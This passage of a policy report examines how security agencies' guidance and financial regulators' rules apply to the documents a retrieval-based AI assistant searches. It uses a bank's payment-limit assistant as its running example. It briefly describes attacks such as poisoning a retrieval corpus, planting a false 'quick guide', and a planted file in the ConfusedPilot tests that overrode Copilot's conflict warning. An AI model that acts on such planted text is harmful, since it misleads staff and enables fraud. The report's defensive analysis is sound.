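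These figures cannot be scaled up to the whole government, because GAO selected agencies that had already reported using generative AI. It left the Department of Defense out of this count because the department is exempt from some of the reporting rules. The totals also include systems that do not search documents, so they are only an upper limit on the number of retrieval systems the 11 agencies reported.

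Figures on AI use in law firms come from surveys and press counts, which depend on what firms are willing to report. Magesh and colleagues cite a January 2024 count in which at least 41 of the 100 largest US firms had begun to use some form of AI, and a survey in which 14% of 1,200 UK lawyers used generative AI at least weekly. Respondents may not know whether a product retrieves documents or how its vendor reviews them.

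Individual public services disclose more about what their assistants search. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a retrieval-based assistant that Portugal opened to the public in January 2025, which draws on the government portal's pages about more than 2,300 services. The Canada Revenue Agency said in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, that its newer, generative chatbot would expand from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November 2025. The size of a corpus shows how much work a review would take, though not whether anyone does one. At ten minutes a page, reading 18,000 pages once would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of one person's working time, and some of the tax rules would change before the reviewer finished.

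## What security agencies and governments have asked for

Official documents on AI security differ in how far they oblige anyone to act. They can be sorted into four levels:

- *Binding law* is a statute or regulation that an authority can enforce. A government's instructions to its own agencies and the terms of its contracts also belong here, though they bind only those agencies and contractors.
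- *A supervisory expectation* is a regulator's account of what it will look for when it examines a firm. A firm that ignores it may break no law, but may have to justify its choice. Bank supervisors often work this way.
- *Voluntary guidance* is advice that carries no penalty.
- *A draft* is a text that its issuer may still change or abandon.

Betancourt (2026) notes in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* that customers, investors and regulators tend to see organisations that follow voluntary frameworks as more secure. But most official texts on AI data focus on the data used to train a model, so a bank has to work out whether they also cover the policies its assistant retrieves.

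### The joint sheet on AI data security

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published a detailed set of voluntary guidance in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is meant for organisations that use AI in their daily work, especially federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends ten practices:

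| Practice | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable sources and provenance | Use authoritative sources where possible, and record where data came from and how it changed in a signed ledger that allows only additions |
| 2. Integrity in storage and transport | Use hashes to detect changes |
| 3. Digital signatures | Sign the original data, and have whoever revises it sign the revision |
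| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Check every request for access, even from inside the network, and isolate sensitive processing |
| 5. Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity, and generally give the system's output the same classification as its input |
| 6. Encryption | Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| 7. Secure storage | Use certified storage devices |
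| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details, for example |
| 9. Secure deletion | Wipe drives before reusing or discarding them |
| 10. Continuing risk assessment | Review the risks regularly against standard frameworks |

Practices 6 to 9 mainly protect confidentiality. The first three do most to protect integrity, but they differ in scope. Practice 1 explicitly covers data for both training and operating AI systems, which would ordinarily include a retrieval corpus. Practice 2 covers AI data in general. Practice 3, which recommends signatures, covers datasets used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that change a model's parameters. Signatures would do most to keep a false "quick guide" out of the bank's corpus, but adding a payments policy to an index changes no parameters, so Practice 3 doesn't strictly apply.

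Other passages support a wider reading. The agencies define a data consumer as someone who uses data they did not produce to build or operate an AI system. They advise data consumers to check a dataset before ingestion, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring the supplier to formally certify that it contains nothing known to be compromised. The bank could ask this of a company that sells it regulatory news. But if a stored dataset fails its certificate check, the agencies tell the operator to abort the training run. The sheet has no equivalent instruction for an assistant, which would be to stop answering from the affected part of the index.

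### Three risks, seen from a retrieval corpus

The agencies divide the risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

The advice on supply chains repeats the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed against split-view and front-running poisoning. The agencies are more cautious about pages crawled from the open web, which have no trusted curator or approved original to compare with. They suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many different sites, and advise organisations that cannot check web data properly not to use it for now. Like voting between passages, requiring agreement between sites can exclude true information that appears in only one place, such as delivery terms published only on a supplier's own site.

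Most of the advice on poisoned data applies before or during training. The agencies suggest adding enough genuine data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but say this works only in training. It would do little for the bank, since Zou and colleagues found that a few planted texts succeeded however large the collection was. The advice on metadata, the descriptive information attached to a document, applies better to retrieval. The agencies treat missing metadata as a security risk and recommend checking that it is complete before use, which would catch an empty "in force until" field.

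Data drift occurs when a working system's inputs gradually diverge from its training data. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that slow changes in performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule could mislead when applied to a retrieval corpus. The bank's payment limit changed overnight for a legitimate reason, and a false quick guide would barely affect average accuracy. The agencies also recommend updating the model to correct drift, but the system would still retrieve the 2023 policy if the bank left it in the index.

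None of the ten practices includes checking that a document is still in force. The sheet's definition of integrity, borrowed from US intelligence agencies, could cover such a check because it requires data to conform to business rules about its relationship with other data. For example, a superseded policy would break a rule that only the latest version is valid.

### Supply chain guidance from eight countries

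The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published voluntary guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The Centre's summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantining and testing data among the main additions.

Quarantine means storing outside data on an isolated system, scanning it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and moving it to internal systems only once it passes. This suits the bank well because the data is checked before ingestion, and in He's experiments a later check let some false claims through. A scan could find hidden instructions in a supplier's contract, but not a plausible false figure.

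The agencies acknowledge that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before the source published the data. They expect records of every change since a dataset was created to help more, but they describe such records as still in development.

The guidance comes close to naming retrieved data in three places. It mentions "knowledge bases", but in connection with retraining. It notes that AI systems keep large amounts of data for training "or context", which fits retrieved passages better. It also warns that poisoned data can carry an indirect prompt injection, which can work without any training. But its main question about poisoning is how an organisation ensures that nobody has tampered with its *training* data.

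The agencies recommend keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, and testing each new version. They don't recommend a similar registry for documents, although the manifest in He's thesis works in the same way. They also tell organisations to require bills of materials for AI and to look up specific advice for the technology they choose, such as OWASP's list of risks. That list has an entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, so readers who followed the reference would find retrieval covered there.

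### NIST's controls for AI systems

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as limits on access, logging and integrity checks. US federal agencies must apply controls from it to their information systems, so the catalogue already covers an agency's retrieval assistant. NIST is now writing overlays for AI, each a selection of controls adapted to one kind of system.

NIST (2025) announced its COSAiS project in August 2025 with a concept paper that proposed five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The security company ObjectSecurity says the generative assistant use case covers RAG systems, but the short description in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* mentions only the creation of new content from patterns in large datasets.

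NIST's project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on 20 October 2026, offers the concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for generative assistants. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026, and the generative and other volumes later in 2026 and in 2027. The page listed neither of the drafts due in June, so the project appears to be running late. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and states that organisations will not have to use the overlays.

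The outline still gives an idea of what a generative overlay might contain. Its two examples are forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants, but several of the controls it proposes match needs at the bank:

| Control | Use for the bank's corpus |
|---|---|
| SI-10(05), restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats | Answer questions about payment limits only from signed policies |
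| CM-05, access restrictions for change | Limit who can edit a policy or add one |
| SR-04, provenance | Keep an inventory entry for each document |
| SI-07, information integrity | Compare hashes of the file and the extracted text |
| AU-02, event logging | Record the passages behind each answer |

These controls are already in the catalogue, so the bank could adopt them without waiting for an overlay. The overlay would add advice on how to apply them, such as whether the stored embeddings need the same protection as the documents.

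In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Betancourt describes the profile as a set of recommended considerations on AI supply chains and other subjects, and says it is voluntary for most organisations.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

NIST changed the name of its project because of a presidential order. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and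 policy documents, but they don't have to alter earlier regulations or contracts. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. Statutes, older documents and other governments still use "AI", so "AI" stands for both terms here.

The change could cause a compliance assistant that relies on keywords to answer a question about federal AI rules from the older documents and miss the newer ones. The abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous, since in SI-10 and SI-07 it stands for system and information integrity, a family of controls that existed long before the order.

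### How US agencies use AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memo binds agencies, and AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, classifies it as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector.

The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must test such a system before launch, assess its impact before and during use, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop any use that does not comply. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also lists continuous performance monitoring. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* explains that uses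 affecting a patient's diagnosis or treatment count as high-impact unless the agency shows otherwise.

These duties concern how a system performs, so they cover the corpus only indirectly. A test before launch can't detect a document that someone plants a month later. Continuous monitoring could, if it includes the questions the attacker is targeting.

Human review can take a system out of the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* gives the example of an official who reads an applicant's record instead of relying on the AI's summary. With a retrieval system, this review might catch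 an altered passage if the official opens the original file independently, but an official who follows the assistant's citation would read the same false text again.

The strict duties may not apply to an assistant that only gives information. On the day of the renaming order, Trump also launched America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer plain-language questions about government services. If it gave someone the wrong deadline for a benefit, that person could lose money even though no agency had made a decision based on the answer.

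### How US agencies buy AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the US government, has adopted a contract clause for AI. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it as a deviation from its normal purchasing rules, so it is policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

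The clause covers AI that the government buys, including document and productivity tools, but generally not AI that contractors use internally. Its central requirement, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, is that contractors must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The government may test the model for truthfulness and suspend it at any time.

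That sentence does not mention retrieved documents, but it would apply to a common retrieval failure. If an agency's assistant found two passages giving different limits, it would have to acknowledge the conflict. Microsoft's Copilot did so in the ConfusedPilot tests until the planted file claimed to take precedence. The word "configure" might also cover the choice of sources, but a contractor could argue that it had made reasonable efforts if the false document came from the agency's own files.

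A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to include principles of truthfulness and political neutrality in new contracts for language models. In October 2026, the Defense Department issued contract wording to implement it. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The department calls compliance mandatory, though its branches may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

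The truthfulness standard applies to the answer, whatever caused the error, but the disclosures are narrower. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) quotes OMB's examples of what a vendor may have to disclose about a model it did not develop: classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters. Retrieval sources are not among them, so a department could receive everything on that list and still not know which documents the product searches, unless it asked.

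### Rules in the UK and Canada

The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, includes principles on securing the supply chain and on documenting data, models and prompts. An organisation can read these principles to include a retrieval corpus. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has more force within government, where central departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools, including those that deal directly with the public. A record can show what kind of data a tool uses, but publishing it does not require anyone to check each document in that data.

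Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments when they use software to make or support administrative decisions. Departments must validate that the data a system collects and uses is relevant, accurate and up to date. The directive doesn't mention retrieval, but this duty fits a retrieval corpus better than most rules written for training data, because a genuine policy that is no longer in force would not be up to date. Like the US rules on high-impact AI, the directive is limited in scope. A chatbot that gives general tax information, as the Canada Revenue Agency's does, may not support any particular administrative decision.

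### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is legally binding on companies and public bodies. Its main duties on robustness and data poisoning apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide whether they qualify for public benefits, or help courts research facts and law. An assistant that tells staff the payment limit would probably not be high-risk, but a retrieval system that the bank's Frankfurt subsidiary used to assess personal loan applications probably would be.

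Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs, and lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate. One is data poisoning, which the article uses to mean manipulating the training dataset, so it does not cover planting a file in a retrieval corpus. The list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, a category that covers retrieved data better. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires directly and on which it bases its output, and a retrieved passage closely matches that definition.

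Two gaps remain even on this reading. An employee with permission to save files may not count as an unauthorised third party, so the duty is clearer for an outsider's email than for an insider's false guide. The second gap is a superseded policy, which involves no attack. Other duties in the Act could cover it, since high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and organisations that use them must ensure that input data under their control is relevant to the purpose. Whether a superseded policy is "relevant" is a matter of interpretation.

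The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The current consolidated law gives the binding date. A compliance assistant with only the 2024 text in its corpus would answer "August 2026" and cite a genuine statute, without warning the reader of later changes.

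### Where each document stands

The binding rules mostly govern results or particular uses, while the detailed advice on checking data is voluntary. None of these documents sets a supervisory expectation.

| Document | Level | Who must follow it | How it reaches retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Through the definition of input data |
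| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Binding instruction | US federal agencies | Through tests of the system's performance |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 and defence wording | Binding instruction and contract terms | Agencies and their vendors | Through the truthfulness of answers |
| GSA clause | Contract terms | Vendors whose contracts include it | Through accuracy, and perhaps "configure" |
| Canadian directive | Binding instruction | Federal departments | Through the data a system uses |
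| UK transparency standard | Binding instruction | Central government departments | Through published descriptions of tools |
| SP 800-53 catalogue | Binding for US agencies, voluntary for others | US federal agencies | Through controls on information in general |
| Joint data security sheet | Voluntary guidance | No one | Names operating data, but limits signatures to training |
| Eight-country supply chain guidance | Voluntary guidance | No one | Through "context" and prompt injection |
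| UK cyber security code | Voluntary guidance | No one | Through principles on data and supply chains |
| NIST overlays for AI | Draft, voluntary once final | No one | Generative volume still to come |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Draft, voluntary for most once final | No one at present | Through AI supply chains in general |

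## What financial regulators have asked for

Bank supervisors developed model risk management to check the statistical models that banks use to price loans, estimate losses and detect fraud, long before banks had AI assistants. In 2026 the US banking agencies removed generative AI from the scope of model risk management, and one of them gave its examiners a separate, non-binding guide to generative AI. Authorities in Singapore, the UK and the EU have used other instruments, some of which apply more directly to a retrieval corpus.

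### Model risk management

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on managing models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had trusted models that underestimated how much losses would occur together in a market crash, and too few independent experts had challenged the models.

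The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 text, keeps its main practices:

- *Validation* tests whether a model works as intended, usually before its first use. Validators examine its design and data, and compare its outputs with what later happened.
- *Monitoring* checks whether the model still performs well as products, customers, data and markets change.
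- *Effective challenge* is critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent, and have enough influence to get the model changed.

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of loans will default, but 5% do. Monitoring reveals the gap, validators look for the cause, and the developers adjust or replace the model.

### Why a changing corpus fits badly

The bank's payment assistant can start giving wrong answers without any change to its model. Suppose validators approved it in June 2025, when the limit for a single approver was £25,000, and the limit fell to £10,000 on 1 July. If the old policy stayed in the index, the answer they validated would now be wrong. If someone then added the false "quick guide", the assistant might answer £50,000. A record of model versions would not reveal either problem.

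Banks usually validate a model again after a material change. A loan model might change once a year, but people add and edit documents in a retrieval system every day. Repeating the full validation each time would be impossible, and treating every new document as routine would leave important changes untested. A bank could instead rerun only the test questions that a new document affects. It could find some of these by checking which questions now retrieve the document, but this would miss the questions affected by the circular on delegated authority, so whoever wrote the circular would have to list them.

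Outcomes are also harder to compare. A bank eventually learns whether a loan defaults, but a payment released on a wrong limit goes through like any other. The bank can detect the error only by comparing the assistant's answer with one from the policy's owner. Average accuracy won't help much. If the assistant got 192 of 200 test questions right last month and now also gets the payment limit wrong, its score falls only from 96% to 95.5%.

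The people who review the system may not be the ones who could challenge its answers. Model validators understand statistics but may not know the payment limit, and the policy's owner may not know that an assistant uses the policy.

The US agencies advise banks to consider risk across all their models, because models that rely on the same data can fail together. This advice fits a retrieval corpus well. If a bank's payments, fraud and customer service assistants all search the same policy library, one altered policy could corrupt the answers of all three. A list of models would reveal this shared risk only if it also recorded which documents each one uses.

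### The April 2026 guidance and its footnote

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates.

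A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For tools outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to base controls on their own risk management and governance practices.

This exclusion may cover only part of a retrieval-augmented system. The language model that writes the answer is out of scope, but the embedding model that ranks the passages may be in scope, because it generates no text and the agencies still apply their principles to non-generative AI. A bank could argue that a similarity score is not a "quantitative estimate" in the intended sense. If the search is in scope, validators should test how often it finds the document currently in force, a task at which searches often failed in Bacellar's experiments.

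The guidance also covers data bought from vendors, such as a feed of regulatory news. Vendors may withhold their methods, but the agencies want banks to understand a product's development data and check that it remains accurate and fit for purpose.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. It therefore ranks below a supervisory expectation on the scale used for security guidance. The agencies can still act when poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

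### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with the presidential order. The framework mainly addresses the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC divides it into 16 components and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For instance, a bank should manage a wrong answer about payments as an operational risk, with AI as one of its causes.

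The OCC's supervisory framework for AI sets no new expectations for banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

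Five components of the OCC's supervisory framework are most relevant to sources. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises those on data governance and cybersecurity. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* covers vendors and testing, and another National Law Review article covers poisoning and record-keeping.

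| Component | What the OCC highlights | How a bank could apply it to retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Data quality, access, retention and lineage (where data came from and how it changed), including for embeddings and logs | Keep an inventory entry for each policy and link every embedding to it |
| Third parties | Changes to a vendor's model or service, reports of incidents, and the vendor's own suppliers | Require notice when a supplier of regulatory news changes its sources |
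| Cybersecurity | Data and model integrity, prompt injection, and data and model poisoning | Compare hashes, restrict who can add files and scan for hidden instructions |
| Testing | Adversarial tests, staged attacks, human judgement, and grading by a language model | Plant a false policy in a test copy of the corpus |
| Documentation and auditability | Records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions | Log the passages behind each answer |

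The mention of embeddings extends data governance beyond the original files to the index, which can contain errors even when the files are correct.

Some of the tests are weaker for retrieval than they appear. For example, grading by a language model, like a faithfulness score, can miss a false passage. A staged attack is more informative because it tests whether a false document can enter the corpus, rank highly and change the system's answer.

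Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. A wrong payment limit is such an event. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or third-party modifications change its behaviour. The same reasoning applies to the corpus, because a new document can also change the system's behaviour.

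### How risky is an assistant that only answers questions?

The OCC suggests sorting AI systems into four tiers of risk, based on factors such as a system's autonomy, the consequences of its decisions and whether those decisions can be reversed. In the OCC's examples, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an autonomous payment agent is in Tier 1, the most critical. Summaries of internal documents for credit memos are in Tier 3, and general questions from employees are in Tier 4, the lowest.

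A bank that looked at consequences would probably place the payment assistant in Tier 3, or in Tier 2 if employees treated its answers as decisive. The assistant answers employees' questions and moves no money, which might suggest Tier 4, but a wrong answer can let a fraudulent payment go out with only one signature, and the payment may be hard to recover. If the bank connected the assistant to its payment system so that the answer determined whether the software requested a second approval, the assistant would come close to Tier 1.

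Tier 3 assumes that a person reviews the output before using it. Crowell & Moring reports that the OCC warns against reducing that person's role to "a nominal click". An employee who doesn't know the limit can't usefully review the answer, so the effective human check is the policy owner's review of the document before it enters the corpus.

Examiners have limited power to require any of this. Their main formal tool is the matter requiring attention, a written finding of a problem that the bank must correct. Since 2 November 2026, under a joint OCC and FDIC rule, they can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. One £40,000 fraud would hardly threaten a large bank, so an examiner who found that no one knew which policies the assistant used could raise the problem but might have no grounds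 for a formal finding.

### The missing joint request and other US proposals

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, announced that the agencies would soon issue a joint request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July the consultancy CRA (2026) described the request as still planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. Banks have therefore had no joint consultation in which to ask, for example, whether changing the documents a system retrieves counts as changing the model.

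In addition to the joint request, the FDIC published its own in late November on how it examines banks' information technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments, whether the rating system is fair, and how examiners should assess banks' responses to AI threats. Comments are due in mid-January 2027. The request concerns technology examinations in general, but a bank could use it to suggest that examiners look at who can write to a corpus.

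The agencies have also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendors, which some banks had applied uniformly to every supplier. Under the proposal, banks would match the intensity of their checks to the assessed risk of each relationship and could accept some remaining risk (The Paypers, *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*). A cheap data feed for a retrieval corpus might therefore deserve more scrutiny than an expensive office supplier. Comments closed on 16 November 2026, and the final guidance would not be enforceable either.

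In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI examination framework with opening questions, a list of documents to request and a worksheet for rating each use of AI. The framework is discretionary, and each state decides how much of it to use, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. The same month, New York's financial regulator explained how firms should carry out the risk assessments that its binding cybersecurity rules already require. Those assessments should cover data flows and vendors, according to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*. The routes by which files reach an assistant's corpus are data flows, so a New York firm has good reason to map them.

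Examiners have meanwhile been questioning banks about AI without waiting for new rules or guidance. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes questions from all three federal agencies about the limits on AI agents, how people approve the agents' actions, whether banks can audit their decisions and how to shut them down. These questions focus on what an agent may do. A bank could answer most of them satisfactorily even if its agent, while staying within its authority, acted on a superseded policy.

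### FINRA and the records of brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokerage firms, published its 2026 annual oversight report in December 2025. FINRA applies its existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and customer communications whatever technology a firm uses, so the report adds suggestions but no new duties. According to FINRA, its firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. The results depend on the quality of those documents.

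FINRA suggests testing systems for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use, and having people check the outputs. If a firm logs only the employee's question as the prompt, a reviewer cannot tell why the answer was £50,000. Logging the full text sent to the model would preserve the retrieved passages, but the reviewer would also need a link from each passage to a dated file to confirm where it came from.

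### Singapore, the UK and the EU

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) was more direct than the US agencies. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on AI risk, including the risks of generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout each use's life, including on data, testing, outside suppliers, monitoring and changes. MAS guidelines are not law, but once these are final, MAS would consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

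The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) already expects some banks to have their models independently validated and to keep an inventory of them. Its 2023 statement on model risk, in force since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The PRA wrote these principles mainly with numerical models in mind, but it defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do because the output may be qualitative. A system that gives a written answer about a payment limit could therefore count as a model under the PRA's definition but not under the US one.

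The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers personally accountable. Those managers would also be accountable for an AI assistant's failures.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers all their information technology without singling out AI. Firms must identify and document their information assets, protect the integrity and authenticity of data, and test and approve changes to their systems in a controlled way. They must also keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. At the Frankfurt subsidiary, these duties apply to the bank's policy library because it is an information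 asset.

DORA also requires firms to protect data from poor administration and human error. If an employee forgets to withdraw the 2023 policy, that is arguably both, so the duty can apply even when there is no attacker.

| Authority | Instrument | Level | Closest link to retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking agencies | April 2026 guidance | Voluntary guidance | Validation of vendors' data, though generative AI is out of scope |
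| OCC | Examiner framework | No new expectations | Data governance, including embeddings |
| FINRA | 2026 oversight report | Suggestions under binding rules | Logs of prompts and outputs |
| MAS | Proposed AI guidelines | Draft in 2025, supervisory expectation once final | Controls on data and changes |
| PRA | Model risk statement | Supervisory expectation | A definition of models that includes written output |
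| FCA | Consumer Duty and senior managers rules | Binding rules | Accountability for results |
| EU | DORA | Binding law | Integrity of data and protection from poor administration |

Supervisors can also press firms in private. The Reuters report describes the Bank of England and the European Central Bank urging banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI. For a corpus, recovery means restoring the last correct index after finding a false document, which requires a backup and a record of later changes.

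### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. The argument is strong for retrieval because a bank must control payment fraud whether employees get the payment limit from an AI assistant, a manual or a colleague. A rule about results also stays valid when the technology changes. Detailed rules can fail to cover a risk. The AI Act, for example, focuses on training data, while DORA's general duty to protect data covers a false policy planted among the documents an assistant retrieves.

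The American Banker article criticizes the April guidance but acknowledges that rigidly applying the 2011 text to language models had created uncertainty and slowed thoughtful adoption. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

The article objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its generative AI, and the bank will have to answer without knowing what is sufficient. Stanley (2026) similarly contends in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to manage the risk without definitive guidance. The OCC published its framework after both articles, which weakens the complaint about silence, but the framework lists things a bank "could" consider and sets no minimum.

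Others want Congress or the agencies to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal agencies had spent the year keeping agentic AI outside their guidance, while state attorneys general want the opposite. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop their new limits on examiners' criticisms. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators' wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance on AI and consumer protection.

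Much of the disagreement is about who should supply the detail. General duties already cover a false or outdated policy, so a bank does not need a new prohibition. But there is no agreed answer to practical questions, such as how soon a bank must remove a superseded document or whether its logs must include retrieved passages. One examiner might accept a month's delay in removing a document, while another might object to a week's. A vendor can also refuse to provide passage logs by arguing that no regulator requires them.

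Industry frameworks can fill part of this gap. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes one with 230 control objectives and argues that firms should treat it as a design standard before supervisors' expectations become firmer. A voluntary standard gives banks and examiners common terms, but the banks with the weakest records have the least reason to adopt it. No one has published evidence on whether banks under stricter or more specific rules control their documents better.

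### Evidence for the payment assistant

The bank could prepare one set of evidence for all these authorities. Its Frankfurt subsidiary must comply with DORA, and its UK business answers to the PRA and the FCA. If it had a federally licensed branch in the US, OCC examiners could apply their framework to it.

| Evidence | What the bank would record | Requests it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | The assistant gives payment limits only from signed policies, and otherwise refers the employee to Payments Risk | OCC on permitted use |
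| Document inventory | Issuer, version, dates in force, hash, and the assistants that use each policy | OCC on data governance, DORA |
| Change record | Who added, replaced or withdrew each document, who approved it, and which questions the bank then retested | DORA, MAS proposals |
| Independent validation | Tests by people who did not build the assistant, including a planted false policy | PRA, OCC on testing |
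| Monitoring results | Answers to high-risk questions, compared with answers that the policy's owner supplied | OCC on monitoring, MAS proposals |
| Answer log | Question, full prompt, passages with their hashes, model version and reply | FINRA, OCC on auditability |
| Supplier file | Contracts, notices of changes, incident reports and rights to audit | DORA, OCC on third parties |
| Recovery test | Time taken to remove a false file, restore the index and list everyone who received the wrong answer | DORA, OCC on resilience |

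Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests stating a system's boundaries in testable terms, and that the OCC may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. By that standard, the bank should record a failure if the assistant gave the correct £10,000 limit but took it from an unsigned note, because the next unsigned note might be wrong.

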